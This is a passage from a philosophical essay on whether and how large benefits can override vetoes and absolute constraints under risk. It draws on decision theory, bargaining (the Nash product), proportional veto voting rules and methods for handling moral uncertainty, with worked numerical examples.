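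Lee-Stronach sketches a solution based on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's principle that an agent should disregard any claim much weaker than a competing one. On this view, cures for headaches have a ceiling only when they compete with something as serious as saving a life, so they would have none when they compete with cures for hangnails. The count of headache cures continues as long as the same person is waiting for life-saving help, and it restarts when someone else's life is at stake. So the donor should spend her second $1,000 on nets if the person she passed over is still at risk.

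This explains why the ceiling exists, but it also makes the ceiling depend on which options are available. Suppose one charity will certainly cure 100 headaches and another has a 50% chance of curing a million. Without a ceiling, the gamble is far better. Adding the charity with the unreliable nets introduces the ceiling. If a life is worth 2, the halving formula then values the certain cures at almost 2, the gamble at almost 1 and the nets at only 0.02. The donor should now switch from the gamble to the certain cures because of a third option she has no intention of choosing. This violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option permissible in a larger set stay permissible when some of the others are removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this principle among the axioms behind expected utility theory, so Lee-Stronach's solution gives up part of the orthodox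 theory that the ceiling was meant to preserve.

A theory with three ranks needs two ceilings. This causes trouble in a case that Barrington adapts from Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, who argue in *Absolutism and its Limits* (2023) that bounding insignificant values "poses myriad problems". If a life is worth 1 million and a dollar is worth 1, Gary should clearly pay the extra dollar for the cleaner car, which saves a life on each trip. But suppose that all the lives he saves can be worth at most 5 million in total, and that turning up at work, in either car, lets him approve an aid plan that saves 5 million people. The first of those lives accounts for 1 million of the ceiling, which leaves an average of less than 0.8 for each of the others. The extra life that the cleaner car saves is worth even less, so on this theory Gary should keep the dollar and let someone die.

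This objection applies only if the value of saving lives has a ceiling. Someone who ranks lives above headaches, and nothing above lives, can let that value grow without limit. She needs a ceiling only if she also holds that no number of lives saved could justify a killing.

### Squeezing the lower rank into a narrow band

Another way to build a ceiling starts from the ranking by pairs. Let *U* be the higher-ranked value and *V* the lower-ranked one, and choose an amount *a* of *U* that no change in *V* may outweigh. Then score each outcome as

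*W* = *U* + (*a*/2) tanh *V*.

The function tanh increases from −1 to 1 without reaching either, so tanh *V* can never change by as much as 2. The second term, (*a*/2) tanh *V*, therefore always changes by less than *a*, and a gain of *a* in *U* outweighs any loss in *V*. Without the division by 2, the second term could change by almost 2*a*, and a large enough gain in *V* could outweigh a loss of *a* in *U*.

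When *U* stays the same, any gain in *V* raises the score, but a gain in expected *V* may not. For example, one option might guarantee a *V* of 1, while another gives a 10% chance of 20 and a 90% chance of 0. The second option has twice the expected *V*, but its expected tanh *V* is only about 0.1, compared with about 0.76 for the first, so the agent should prefer the first.

Suppose *U* is minus the number of deaths and *a* is 2 in 10 million. If *V* is 0 without the benefit, adding to it can raise the score by at most *a*/2, so no finite benefit can justify a risk of 1 in 10 million or more. But if *V* starts far below zero, because people are already suffering badly, a large enough benefit can justify a risk of almost 2 in 10 million. The threshold therefore depends on where the zero of the lower scale lies, and anyone who uses the formula has to justify that choice.

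### Weights that imitate a ranking

Finite weights can reproduce a ranking, even with no ceiling on value, if the quantity of the lower-ranked good is limited. In linguistics, Optimality Theory describes a grammar as a ranking of constraints on linguistic forms, in which no number of violations of a lower constraint outweighs one violation of a higher one. The linguist Alan Prince (2007) asks in *Let the decimal system do it for you* when a numerical score can reproduce such a ranking.

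Suppose one form violates the lower constraint twice and another violates the higher one once. The first should win, meaning it should have the lower score. With weights of 2 for the higher constraint and 1 for the lower, both forms score 2. With weights of 3 and 1, they score 2 and 3, so the first wins. But if the first form violates the lower constraint a third time, the two tie again, and if it does so a fourth time, it loses. The weight of the higher constraint has to be greater than the highest total that violations of the lower one can reach.

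With three constraints and at most two violations of each, weights of 9, 3 and 1 are enough to make each constraint outweigh all the lower ones, since two violations of each of the lower two add up to only 8. Decimal digits work the same way, with weights of 100, 10 and 1. A form that violates the lower two constraints twice each scores 22, which is less than the 100 for a single violation of the top constraint. This works for up to nine violations of each constraint, because ten would score the same as one violation of the next constraint up.

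The same method works for headaches if there is a limit on how many people can have one. Suppose there are 8 billion people with at most one headache each, and a death is as bad as 10 billion headaches. Then a certain death always outweighs the headaches. But a risk *p* of one death counts as 10 billion × *p* headaches, so relieving everyone would justify any risk below 80%.

For the veto to hold at every risk of 1 in 5 million or more, a death has to count as much as some number of headaches above 40 quadrillion (8 billion × 5 million). The drive's 1 in 100 million risk then counts as much as over 400 million headaches, and the driver should stay at home unless she can relieve at least that many. Larger weights extend the veto to smaller risks, but they also increase the number of headaches needed to justify each risk that remains permissible. If options that differ in risk must differ by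 at least some fixed amount, a large enough weight reproduces the whole ranking by pairs, including its ban on ordinary driving.

In all these cases, a finite *b* above *pD*/*u* would still override the veto, and the limit on headaches only prevents *b* from getting that large. Prince points out a similar gap in grammar. Any finite collection of data has a largest number of violations, so some set of weights fits it, but a grammar covers an entire language.

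Prince's own method needs no limit. He writes a decimal point, then writes each constraint's violation count as that many ones followed by a zero, starting with the highest constraint. Two violations of the lower constraint become .0110, and one violation of the higher becomes .100. The counts 0, 3, 1 and 2 become .0111010110. The worse form is the one whose number has a 1 at the first digit where the two numbers differ, however many ones come later.

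These numbers are not weighted sums, because the first violation of the top constraint adds 1/10, the next 1/100 and so on. Their total therefore never reaches 1/9. If we used the numbers to score how bad deaths are, one certain death would score 0.1, while a 90% chance of a thousand deaths would have a slightly lower expected score. This is no objection to Prince's method, which needs only an order among forms, but his numbers fail over gambles just as the score −*d* − *n*/(*n* + 1) did.

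### Pass marks

Scoring schemes with several criteria usually have limited scales. In *Veto Values in Group Decision Making within MAUT*, Jiménez-Martín, Sabio and Mateos start from the standard additive model, in which an option's total is the weighted sum of its scores on each criterion and the weights add up to 1. If each score runs from 0 to 1, so does the total. In this model, a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another.

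A pass mark can turn one criterion into a veto. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria have a total weight of 0.6. An option with a safety score of 0 gets at most 0.6 overall. It always fails if the pass mark is 0.7, but if the pass mark is 0.5, it can pass by scoring well enough on the other criteria. So a score of 0 on one criterion acts as a veto exactly when the weights of the other criteria add up to less than the pass mark.

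With a mark of 0.7, an option also fails if its safety score is positive but below 0.25, since 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.7. The mark therefore sets a harm threshold, though nobody chose 0.25 directly. An option with full marks for safety also fails if it earns less than half of the other points.

Giving several criteria a veto requires a very high pass mark, because each criterion's weight must be greater than 1 minus the mark. If five criteria each have a weight of 0.2, the mark must be above 0.8 for all of them to have a veto. An option that scores 0.75 on every criterion would then fail, even though it does badly on none.

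The mark gives little protection against risk if it applies to the expected score. An option that is perfect except for a probability *p* of scoring 0 on safety has an expected score of 1 − 0.4*p*. With a mark of 0.7, the option passes at any risk up to 75%. Ruling out a 1% risk would require a mark above 0.996, which hardly any option could reach.

No finite *b* overrides a veto of this kind when an option is certain to fail on safety, because a benefit can't earn more than full marks on its own criterion. This depends on capping the score at 1. Suppose an analyst gives full marks for curing a million headaches, and a later option would cure a billion. The extra cures add nothing to the score if she keeps the cap, but if she lets the score go above 1, enough cures can lift an unsafe option over the threshold.

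### Constraints that give way

Huemer's alternative to absolute priority is to give the reason against a violation a finite weight *W*, which requires no ceiling on benefits. He measures *W* by the amount of some simple good needed to outweigh the reason, so in the standard case the option is justified once *b* is greater than *pW*. Huemer says that both Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and the ethics of W. D. Ross, who recognised several basic duties that can outweigh one another, can treat risk this way.

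It is hard to find a *W* that gives plausible results for both large and small risks. If curing one headache is enough to justify the drive to the pharmacy, *W* can't be more than 100 million headaches. Relieving slightly more than that would then justify killing someone for certain, and 100 million headaches is only one for every 80 people in the world. If *W* is a trillion headaches, the drive is justified only if it relieves more than 10,000. A ceiling on benefits avoids this choice, but only by making some headaches count for less than others.

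Threshold deontology, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends, treats a constraint as absolute until the stakes reach some high level. Nozick left room for such a view by allowing a possible exception for catastrophic moral horror. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, an agent may not kill an innocent person to save 999 others but may do so to save 1,000, so a finite amount of averted harm overrides the veto. But the theorist can still deny that headaches count towards the threshold, in which case preventing any number of headaches would not justify the killing.

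A defender of a threshold must also say what happens above it. If the threshold is 1,000 lives and the agent simply minimises deaths once it is reached, she may kill 999 people to save 1,000. If the threshold applies to each victim separately, she may kill 999 only if doing so saves 999,000. Applying it to each victim also avoids a problem with repeated acts. Suppose the agent can kill one person to save 500 and a second person to save another 500. With a single threshold for the total stakes, each killing is forbidden on its own, but the two together reach the threshold. With a threshold for each victim, both killings are forbidden whether she considers them together or separately.

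Critics object that any such threshold is arbitrary. In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Larry Alexander asks why the line should fall at one number of lives and not at a slightly different one. He adds that an agent one life short of the threshold could reach it by pulling another person into danger, and then kill an innocent person to save them all. A defender could refuse to count dangers that the agent created for this purpose, but the constraint would then depend on how the stakes arose as well as how large they are.

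Moore compares the arbitrariness objection to asking how many stones make a heap. There are clear cases on both sides, and the fact that we can't name the exact number doesn't show that they don't differ. This is a good answer to the demand for a precise number, but it doesn't explain why saving lives should have no power to justify a killing below the threshold and then suddenly acquire it.

On a different reply, the threshold is the point at which the reasons balance. If the reason against killing an innocent person is as strong as the reason to save 1,000 others, 999 being too few is no more mysterious than a slightly lighter object failing to tip a scale. Near the threshold, the options are almost equally well supported, so the strength of the reasons doesn't jump. But this reply turns the constraint into Huemer's finite weight *W*, so the saved lives count from the start and the constraint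 is only hard to outweigh.

Risk pushes the theory in the same direction. If an agent may not run any risk of killing someone unless 1,000 lives are at stake, she may not drive. If the requirement shrinks in proportion to the risk, as in *pW*, a 1 in 100 million chance of killing requires a benefit worth one hundred-thousandth of a life. For it to be permissible to drive to relieve a headache, she then has to compare headaches with lives after all.

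### Limits with a margin

A veto can also weaken gradually. Jiménez-Martín and colleagues describe a couple buying a home. One partner would reject any flat smaller than 40 square metres, and the other any flat smaller than 60. Their model can treat sizes up to 40 as a veto range, in which a flat scores 0 overall, and sizes between 40 and 60 as an adjustment range. There, the model multiplies the points for size by a factor that rises from 0 to 1, so a flat of 50 square metres keeps half of them.

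The overall score is

*v* × (*w*₁*u*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂*d*₂ + …),

where each *w* is a criterion's weight, *u* is the option's score on it and *d* is the adjustment factor. The number *v* is 0 if the option falls in the veto range of any criterion, and 1 otherwise. In a numerical example with seven options, the option with the best score on the second criterion, 85 out of 100, ends up in joint last place because it scores exactly 10 on the third, where the veto range ends at 10. Another option scores 26 on a criterion whose veto range ends at 25. It stays in the running and keeps a quarter of its points for that criterion.

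Even with the adjustment range, the score jumps at the limit. Suppose size has a weight of 0.4 and a flat is perfect in every other respect. At 40 square metres it scores 0, but just above 40 it scores 0.6, because the factor reduces only the points for size. Multiplying the whole score by the factor would make it rise smoothly from 0. If benefits had no maximum score, a flat of 50 square metres would then need twice the usual benefits to reach a given total, a flat of 41 would need 20 times the usual benefits, and no finite benefit would be enough for a flat of 40.

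The same device could soften a risk threshold. Suppose the factor applies to the benefits in the standard case and falls from 1 at a risk of 1 in 10 million to 0 at 1 in 1 million. As the risk approaches 1 in 1 million, the *b* needed to override the veto grows without limit, and at or above that risk no finite *b* is enough. This removes the sudden change from an easily justified risk to a forbidden one. But two independent risks just below the limit together still exceed it, so the problem of the two skiers remains.

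## Vetoes held by one person or one moral theory among several

A buyer who rejects every flat smaller than 60 square metres need not think that a flat of 59 square metres would be infinitely bad. She might take it if it had a garden or cost much less. When one party holds a veto, benefits to others can't override it, even if the party's own loss is finite and fairly small. Enough value can still change the outcome, but only if it leads the party to consent.

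### Compensation and consent

Suppose a town wants to build a road across Ana's garden. The road is worth $200,000 to the drivers who would use it, and Ana would need $50,000 to be no worse off. If she can refuse, the drivers have to make her an offer. If she accepts $80,000, she gains $30,000 and they gain $120,000. If the road were worth only $40,000 to them, they couldn't compensate her and still gain. So the size of the benefit matters, much as it does when a vetoed event has a finite disvalue *D*. But a benefit above $50,000 only makes a deal possible. Ana may still refuse any offer, even $8 million, and then the town may not build.

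Economists often ask instead whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed versions of this test, now called the Kaldor–Hicks test, in 1939. The road passes because the $200,000 gain exceeds Ana's $50,000 loss, whether or not anyone pays her. If nobody does, she loses $50,000 and the whole surplus goes to other people. Under this test, a large enough benefit to others overrides her veto, just as it would if we added up utilities. Paying her respects the veto only if she was free to reject the payment.

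In the standard case, getting one person's consent may take only a small payment. If the drive to the pharmacy exposes a pedestrian to a probability *p* of a loss *D*, a payment slightly above *pD* would leave her better off in expectation. But a thousand pedestrians may be walking along the route, and if each has a veto, a single refusal stops the trip. Each also has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the surplus, so negotiations can fail even if the driver could afford to pay every pedestrian the least she would accept.

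Psychologists call a value "sacred" if people won't trade it for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. If Ana's parents are buried in the garden, she may find the offer insulting, and a higher offer may insult her more. She objects to trading the graves for money, which doesn't imply that losing them would be infinitely bad for her. She might let a builder repair her roof at a small risk of damaging them, which she couldn't do if any chance of damage were infinitely bad. She might even agree to move them to save a neighbour's life. For the drivers, the result is the same as if her loss were infinite, since no payment is enough, and they may be unable to tell whether she has no price or is bargaining for a better one.

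### Committees that need everyone's agreement

If a group changes course only when no member loses, its choices can look odd even if every member has an ordinary utility function. John Wentworth, in *Why Not Subagents?*, gives an example in which he and his co-author David have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
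| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Someone sometimes offers to replace John and David's pizza with another. They accept if both prefer the new one; otherwise, one of them vetoes the trade. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of these. Even if pepperoni were worth a million to John, David would still veto giving up anchovy for it.

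The pair's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function can represent them. If having no preference between two toppings meant they were equally good, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then tie, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The pair's final pizza also depends on the order of the offers. Starting from cheese, they keep whichever of anchovy and pepperoni they are offered first.

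Wentworth once thought there was nothing wrong with such preferences, since nobody can exploit the pair. He now argues that the pair is wasting an opportunity. John vetoes moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes moves from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up these vetoes, some mushroom pizzas would in effect become pepperoni pizzas, a change both men want. The pair would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

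This contract can be a bad deal for one of them if some offers are more common than others. Suppose that over 100 evenings, John's promise would turn 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, while David's would turn 30 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. John would lose 10 units on the first change and gain 60 on the second. David would gain 20 and lose 30, so he wouldn't sign. Wentworth solves this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, and a lottery held when they sign decides whether David gives up his.

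| Chance that David gives up his veto | John's expected gain | David's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −10 |
| 2/3 | 30 | 0 |
| 5/12 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 15 |

If the chance is 1/3, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and the only overall change is that 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Wentworth argues that a similar contract is available whenever a group prefers B to A but can't rank some third option against either. Groups that keep signing such contracts end up acting as if they had a single utility function.

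The argument doesn't show that enough benefit can override an absolute veto. Suppose John cared above all about having less anchovy and David above all about having more. They could still agree on a chance of 1/3, but no other, because only that chance leaves the expected amount of anchovy unchanged. The ranking by pairs permits this kind of contract because the options tie on the first entry. Someone who thought accepting anchovy violated a side constraint couldn't sign at all.

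Wentworth raises several problems with his own proposal. John and David ignore the future when they accept or veto a trade, but plan for it when they sign the contract. This could make sense if a designer or evolution had shaped their preferences in advance. If they also planned ahead while trading, they would value a topping partly for what they could later exchange it for. That value changes with time and information, so the contract would also have to specify how their preferences should change. They may also disagree about which offers to expect. In that case, there may be no pair of probabilities that looks good to both, although they could bet on the offers.

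### Adding gains or multiplying them

Any chance between 1/6 and 2/3 makes both men better off, so they still have to choose one. If they maximise the sum of their gains, they choose a chance of 1, for a total of 40. But David would lose 10, so he would refuse.

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains instead. A party's gain is how much more it gets than it would without a deal (the no-agreement point). In the pizza example, the product is highest at a chance of 5/12, where it is 15 × 7.5 = 112.5. At 1/3 it is 100, and at 1/6 or 2/3 it is zero because one man gains nothing.

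When the parties' gains are multiplied together, a zero for one party cancels any gain to the others. If one person gains nothing and another gains a million units, the product is zero, so an option that gives each of them one unit ranks higher. (Options that make anyone worse off have to be excluded first, since two losses would multiply to a positive number.) But a very small gain is enough to lift this veto. If the first person gains a thousandth of a unit and the other still gains a million, the product is 1,000, which is higher than the 100 produced by a gain of 10 units for each.

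The product is more protective when the parties can divide the surplus. The road produces a surplus of $150,000 after covering Ana's loss. If everyone's utility rises in proportion to money, and the drivers bargain as one party, the product is highest when Ana gets half the surplus, for a total payment of $125,000 including compensation for her loss. An option that gives someone only a token gain can have the highest product only when the options don't allow a more even split.

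Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. A gain's logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the gain approaches zero, so gaining nothing counts as infinitely bad. However, this threshold lies at the no-agreement point rather than at any particular harm. In the standard case, if one person bears the risk and others get all the benefits, her expected gain is −*pD*, and she can veto the option at every *p* above zero, however large *b* is. If she receives slightly more than *pD* in compensation, a large enough *b* can make the option best.

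Do people prefer compromises that multiply? Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would affect three equally large groups, for instance by cutting the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, the savings in dollars were:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
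|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. Such a split occurs in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios when every outcome is 1, 51 or 101, and the main test used 18 of them. Some participants saw an area chart, on which the proposal with the highest sum covers the largest area, and some saw a three-dimensional chart, on which the one with the highest product has the largest volume. Others saw both charts or neither, with 102 participants and 216 responses in each condition.

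| Charts | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

The sum wasn't popular even among people who saw the area chart, which should have helped it. The result without charts is harder to interpret, because many participants probably found the bare numbers difficult. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of responses without charts picked it, compared with 73% for people who saw the area chart.

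The study supports the product as a description of fair compromise, but it doesn't test a veto. No group could refuse a proposal, and the lowest outcome was always 1, so no proposal had a product of zero. People may prefer the third proposal just because it treats the groups equally. But when Moore and colleagues tested a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality, participants still preferred the proposal with the highest product wherever the two methods gave different results. Choosing the highest product doesn't always protect the worst-off group, though. Savings of 1, 101 and 101 have a higher product than savings of 21 for each group.

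### Rationed vetoes

If every member of a group can veto everything, one person can block any change. A voting rule can prevent this by limiting how many options each person may strike out. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces this approach to Mueller, who proposed "voting by veto" in 1978. Each voter makes one proposal, and the status quo is also on the list. The voters then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. With *n* voters and *n* + 1 options, one option survives, and nobody gets their worst outcome.

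The order of the voters can decide the result. Suppose two people each like their own proposal best, the other's second and the status quo least. If the first to move strikes out the status quo, the second then strikes out the first person's proposal, and the second person's proposal wins.

Moulin removed this dependence in 1981 by giving vetoes to coalitions in proportion to their size. With *m* options and *n* voters, a coalition of *k* voters can veto *mk*/*n* options, rounded up to a whole number, minus 1. It blocks an option if its members all prefer certain other options and it can veto all the rest. The options that no coalition blocks form the "proportional veto core", which Moulin proved is never empty.

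Ianovski and Kondratev describe 100 people choosing among *a*, *b* and *c*. Sixty prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, while the other 40 prefer *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. The number of options a group can veto is the total number of options times the group's share of the voters, rounded up, minus 1. For the 40, 3 × 40/100 = 1.2, which rounds up to 2, so they have one veto. The 60 also have one. The 40 veto *a* and the 60 veto *c*, which leaves *b*. Majority rule would choose *a*, but the 40 can block it no matter how much the 60 would gain from it.

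The number of people in favour still matters, because a single voter can determine whether the minority has a veto. If the minority shrinks to 33, its share of the vetoes is 0.99, which rounds up to 1. Subtracting 1 leaves it with no veto, while the other 67 voters now have two and can secure *a*.

Dividing vetoes this way would not help the victim in Norcross's example. When there are only two options, a coalition needs more than half the votes to have a veto, so the victim would have none against two headache sufferers. In general, a single voter has a veto only if there are more options than voters. Proportional vetoes protect large minorities from majorities, but they give almost no protection to one person outnumbered by many others.

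Voters may also want to veto an option just because it ranks near the bottom of a list of good ones. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) address this by asking voters which options they find acceptable as well as how they rank them. They aim to decide which options society should consent to, and there may be several or none. Each voter gets an equal budget for excluding options, but may not use it to help exclude one she finds acceptable.

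Suppose ten voters face ten options, and three of them share the same ranking and approve of nothing. Under the basic rule, a coalition of *k* out of *n* voters can block an option if it prefers more than a share 1 − *k*/*n* of all options to it. For these three voters that share is 70%, so they can block their bottom two options. Dong and colleagues prefer a second rule, which compares the size of the coalition with the number of people who approve of the option. If the other seven voters approve of everything, the ratio is 3/7, so the three can block any option to which they prefer more than 4/7 of the list, which means their bottom four. If most voters disapprove of an option, the second rule blocks it even if they can't agree on anything better.

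In one test, Dong and colleagues built 60 cases from a survey of 301 people about who should have priority for a kidney transplant. Each case had 100 possible recipients as the options. In 37 cases, simple majority approval let through an option that a minority could have blocked with less than its normal budget. In all 60 cases, the basic veto rule let through an option that fewer than half the voters approved of. The second rule avoided both faults.

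Real institutions often limit vetoes less carefully. According to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025), 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly could use a "petition of concern" to require that a proposal win support from both communities. Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. Nine concerned the Irish language, a typical communal interest, but 19 concerned welfare reform and five concerned same-sex marriage. In Belgium, either language group in parliament can trigger an "alarm bell", which suspends a bill for 30 days while the government looks for a solution. If the government finds none, it will almost certainly have to resign, and language groups have hardly ever used the procedure.

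*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* proposes requiring parties to justify these vetoes instead of limiting how many they can use. Ana can refuse to sell without giving a reason, but a party would have to explain its veto in terms that others could reasonably accept, for instance by appealing to human rights law. This would stop a community from using its veto for ordinary party politics, but the community would no longer have the final say about what its vital interests are.

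### A slight credence in infinite wrongness

A single person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar problem. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine that Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth 9.99 (10 for the lives minus 0.01 for the harm). He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong.

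A popular method calculates an option's expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of its scores on each theory, weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. If the absolutist theory gives the lie a score of minus infinity, the average is also minus infinity. Doug should then let ten people die because of a theory he considers almost certainly false. Saving ten billion people wouldn't change the result, and neither would lowering his credence in the theory to one in a trillion. So under this method, an agent who believes that enough value can override any veto must still obey one unless she is completely certain of that belief.

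Doug soon can't use the method to choose. He should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so the average for telling the truth is minus infinity too. If he also gives some credence to theories on which each choice is infinitely right, the averages are undefined.

Doug can't easily avoid this by giving absolutism no credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject absolutism, but they think complete certainty would be unreasonable, since evidence could change their minds, such as learning that all their intellectual peers had come to accept it after long reflection. Their main reply is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when people are uncertain about ordinary facts, so whatever solves that problem should solve this one. They also suggest two ways of comparing the theories that would let Doug lie.

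One option is to treat the lie as equally bad on both theories. In the ranking by pairs, the lie then subtracts 0.01 from the first entry on both. Saving ten lives adds 10 to the first entry on this version of utilitarianism, but saving lives affects only the second entry on absolutism. Suppose Doug has 1% credence in absolutism and credence *c* in this version of utilitarianism. The expected first entry of the lie is then 9.99*c* − 0.0001, which is positive if *c* is above about 0.001%. As long as *c* isn't zero, saving enough lives makes the lie the better option.

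But this comparison favours utilitarianism as heavily as the first one favoured absolutism. An agent 99% sure of absolutism and 1% sure of this version of utilitarianism should still lie to save the ten. MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural to assume that the theories agree about the value of saving a life, in which case the wrongness of the lie outweighs any finite benefit. They recommend dividing one's credence between the two comparisons. The lie is then permissible, because even a small credence in the second comparison is enough.

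The other suggestion is that absolutism only ranks options, without specifying how much worse one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues would turn such a ranking into numbers with the Borda rule, which scores an option by the number of options below it minus the number above it. They would then rescale each theory's scores so that all theories have the same variance, a measure of spread. In Doug's case, the lie scores 1 on utilitarianism and −1 on absolutism, so its weighted average is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Telling the truth averages −0.98, so Doug should lie.

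If he rescales the theories separately for each choice, however, the number of lives makes no difference. With only two options, the lie would still score 1 on utilitarianism even if it cured just one headache. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, objects that rescaling can also leave a theory with almost no influence because of an option that nobody would choose. Suppose all theories agree that one option is terrible, but half of them place it 10 billion times further below the best option than the next worst. Equalising the variance then pushes these theories' scores for the reasonable options so close together that the theories barely affect the choice among those options. A theory with enormous stakes can dominate every choice if the theories aren't rescaled, but rescaling may leave it with hardly any effect on choices among the other options.

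Tarsney tentatively prefers to combine theories in stages, so that nobody has to invent numbers for a theory that has none. The agent first averages the scores from theories whose scores are comparable. She then treats the result as a single verdict and weighs it against the verdicts of the other theories.

In Tarsney's example, the brakes have failed on Carl's truck, which is about to kill five people. Betty can save them only by blowing up the truck, killing Carl and destroying the priceless works of art he is carrying. She has four theories:

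| Theory | Credence | Kill Carl | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain count | 30% | −30 | −100 |
| Art counts too | 30% | −230 | −100 |
| Killing innocent threats is right | 25% | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Killing innocent threats is wrong | 15% | Impermissible | Permissible |

The first two theories give weighted totals of −78 for killing Carl and −60 for doing nothing, so together they favour doing nothing. Their combined credence of 60%, plus the last theory's 15%, outweighs the remaining 25%, so Betty should do nothing. If she had instead added up the credence behind each theory's own verdict, she would have killed Carl, by 55% to 45%.

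Applied to Doug, this method gives absolutism only 1% of the weight, because "impermissible" has no magnitude. Lying therefore wins easily. But the size of the benefit again has no effect on the second stage. If Doug's credence in absolutism were 51%, no number of lives would justify the lie, while at 49% any net benefit on the utilitarian side would be enough. This resembles the threshold of one half that Tarsney derived from stochastic dominance. An absolutist might also object that the second stage ignores part of her theory, which may rank two lies as worse than one.

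### Parliaments and bargains between theories

An agent could also imagine her theories as parties in a parliament. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each theory delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to make concessions to a small party. But the agent actually takes the option with the most votes, so an option with fewer votes can't win by chance.

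Assigning infinite importance to everything doesn't get a theory more delegates. In Doug's case, one absolutist would face 99 utilitarians, who could outvote him. He might offer to support them on other questions in return for their votes against lying, but they won't give up ten lives for one vote.

Newberry and Ord concede that majority decisions can form a cycle. If three equally large parties rank three options differently, a two-thirds majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. Taking decisions separately can also make every party worse off. In an example that Tarsney uses against methods that ignore the size of each theory's scores, three equally credible theories face three choices. In each choice, one option is worth 1 to two of the theories and nothing to the third. The other is worth 10 to the third theory and nothing to the first two. If the majority wins every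 time, each theory ends up with 2. If the minority wins every time, each ends up with 10. Delegates could agree to let the minority win each time if they considered all three choices together. But the more decisions they consider together, the harder it is to work out what they would agree to.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace the parliament with a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory, and accepts a deal only if it improves on spending that share alone. The chosen deal is the one with the highest Nash product, which is the theories' gains multiplied together. If one deal gives two theories gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the sums are equal, but the first is chosen because its product is 16 and the second's is 12.

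Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is bad. If a representative of each theory spends half of Jane's savings, one will pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and their efforts will cancel out. Both consider malaria nets worth buying, though less important. The Nash product is highest if all the money goes to nets.

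Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a million doesn't change this result, because every product becomes a million times larger and the same option still has the largest one. Scaling up a theory's stakes therefore can't make it dominate the decision, and nobody has to compare its units with those of other theories. This answers the problem of fanaticism when stakes are very large but finite. But Kaczmarek and colleagues restrict the method to finite scores whose differences can be compared, so it doesn't directly cover a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong.

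Whether a theory with little credence gets a veto depends on what happens if the bargainers reach no agreement. If the agent would then do nothing, the lie is worse for absolutism than no deal, and its representative could block the lie with only 1% credence. Giving absolutism less weight in the product wouldn't remove the veto, because the bargainers may not choose an option that leaves any of them worse off than no deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each representative control only its own share.

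For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that, without a deal, a lottery decides which theory the agent follows, with chances equal to her credences. If she has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, she has a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". All three also offer an alternative, in which the agent does whatever the lottery is most likely to select. She then doesn't push the man, and Doug tells the lie.

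A theory's representative can still protect what matters most under that theory by conceding something else. In an example that Kaczmarek and colleagues take from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Jenny can either kill one person or let two die, and can give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two moral theories. One slightly favours the killing but puts much more weight on reducing extinction risk. The other slightly favours helping the homeless but puts much more weight on not killing. If she makes the decisions together, the theories' representatives can agree that she won't kill and will spend the money on extinction risk. If she makes them separately, the representatives have nothing to trade.
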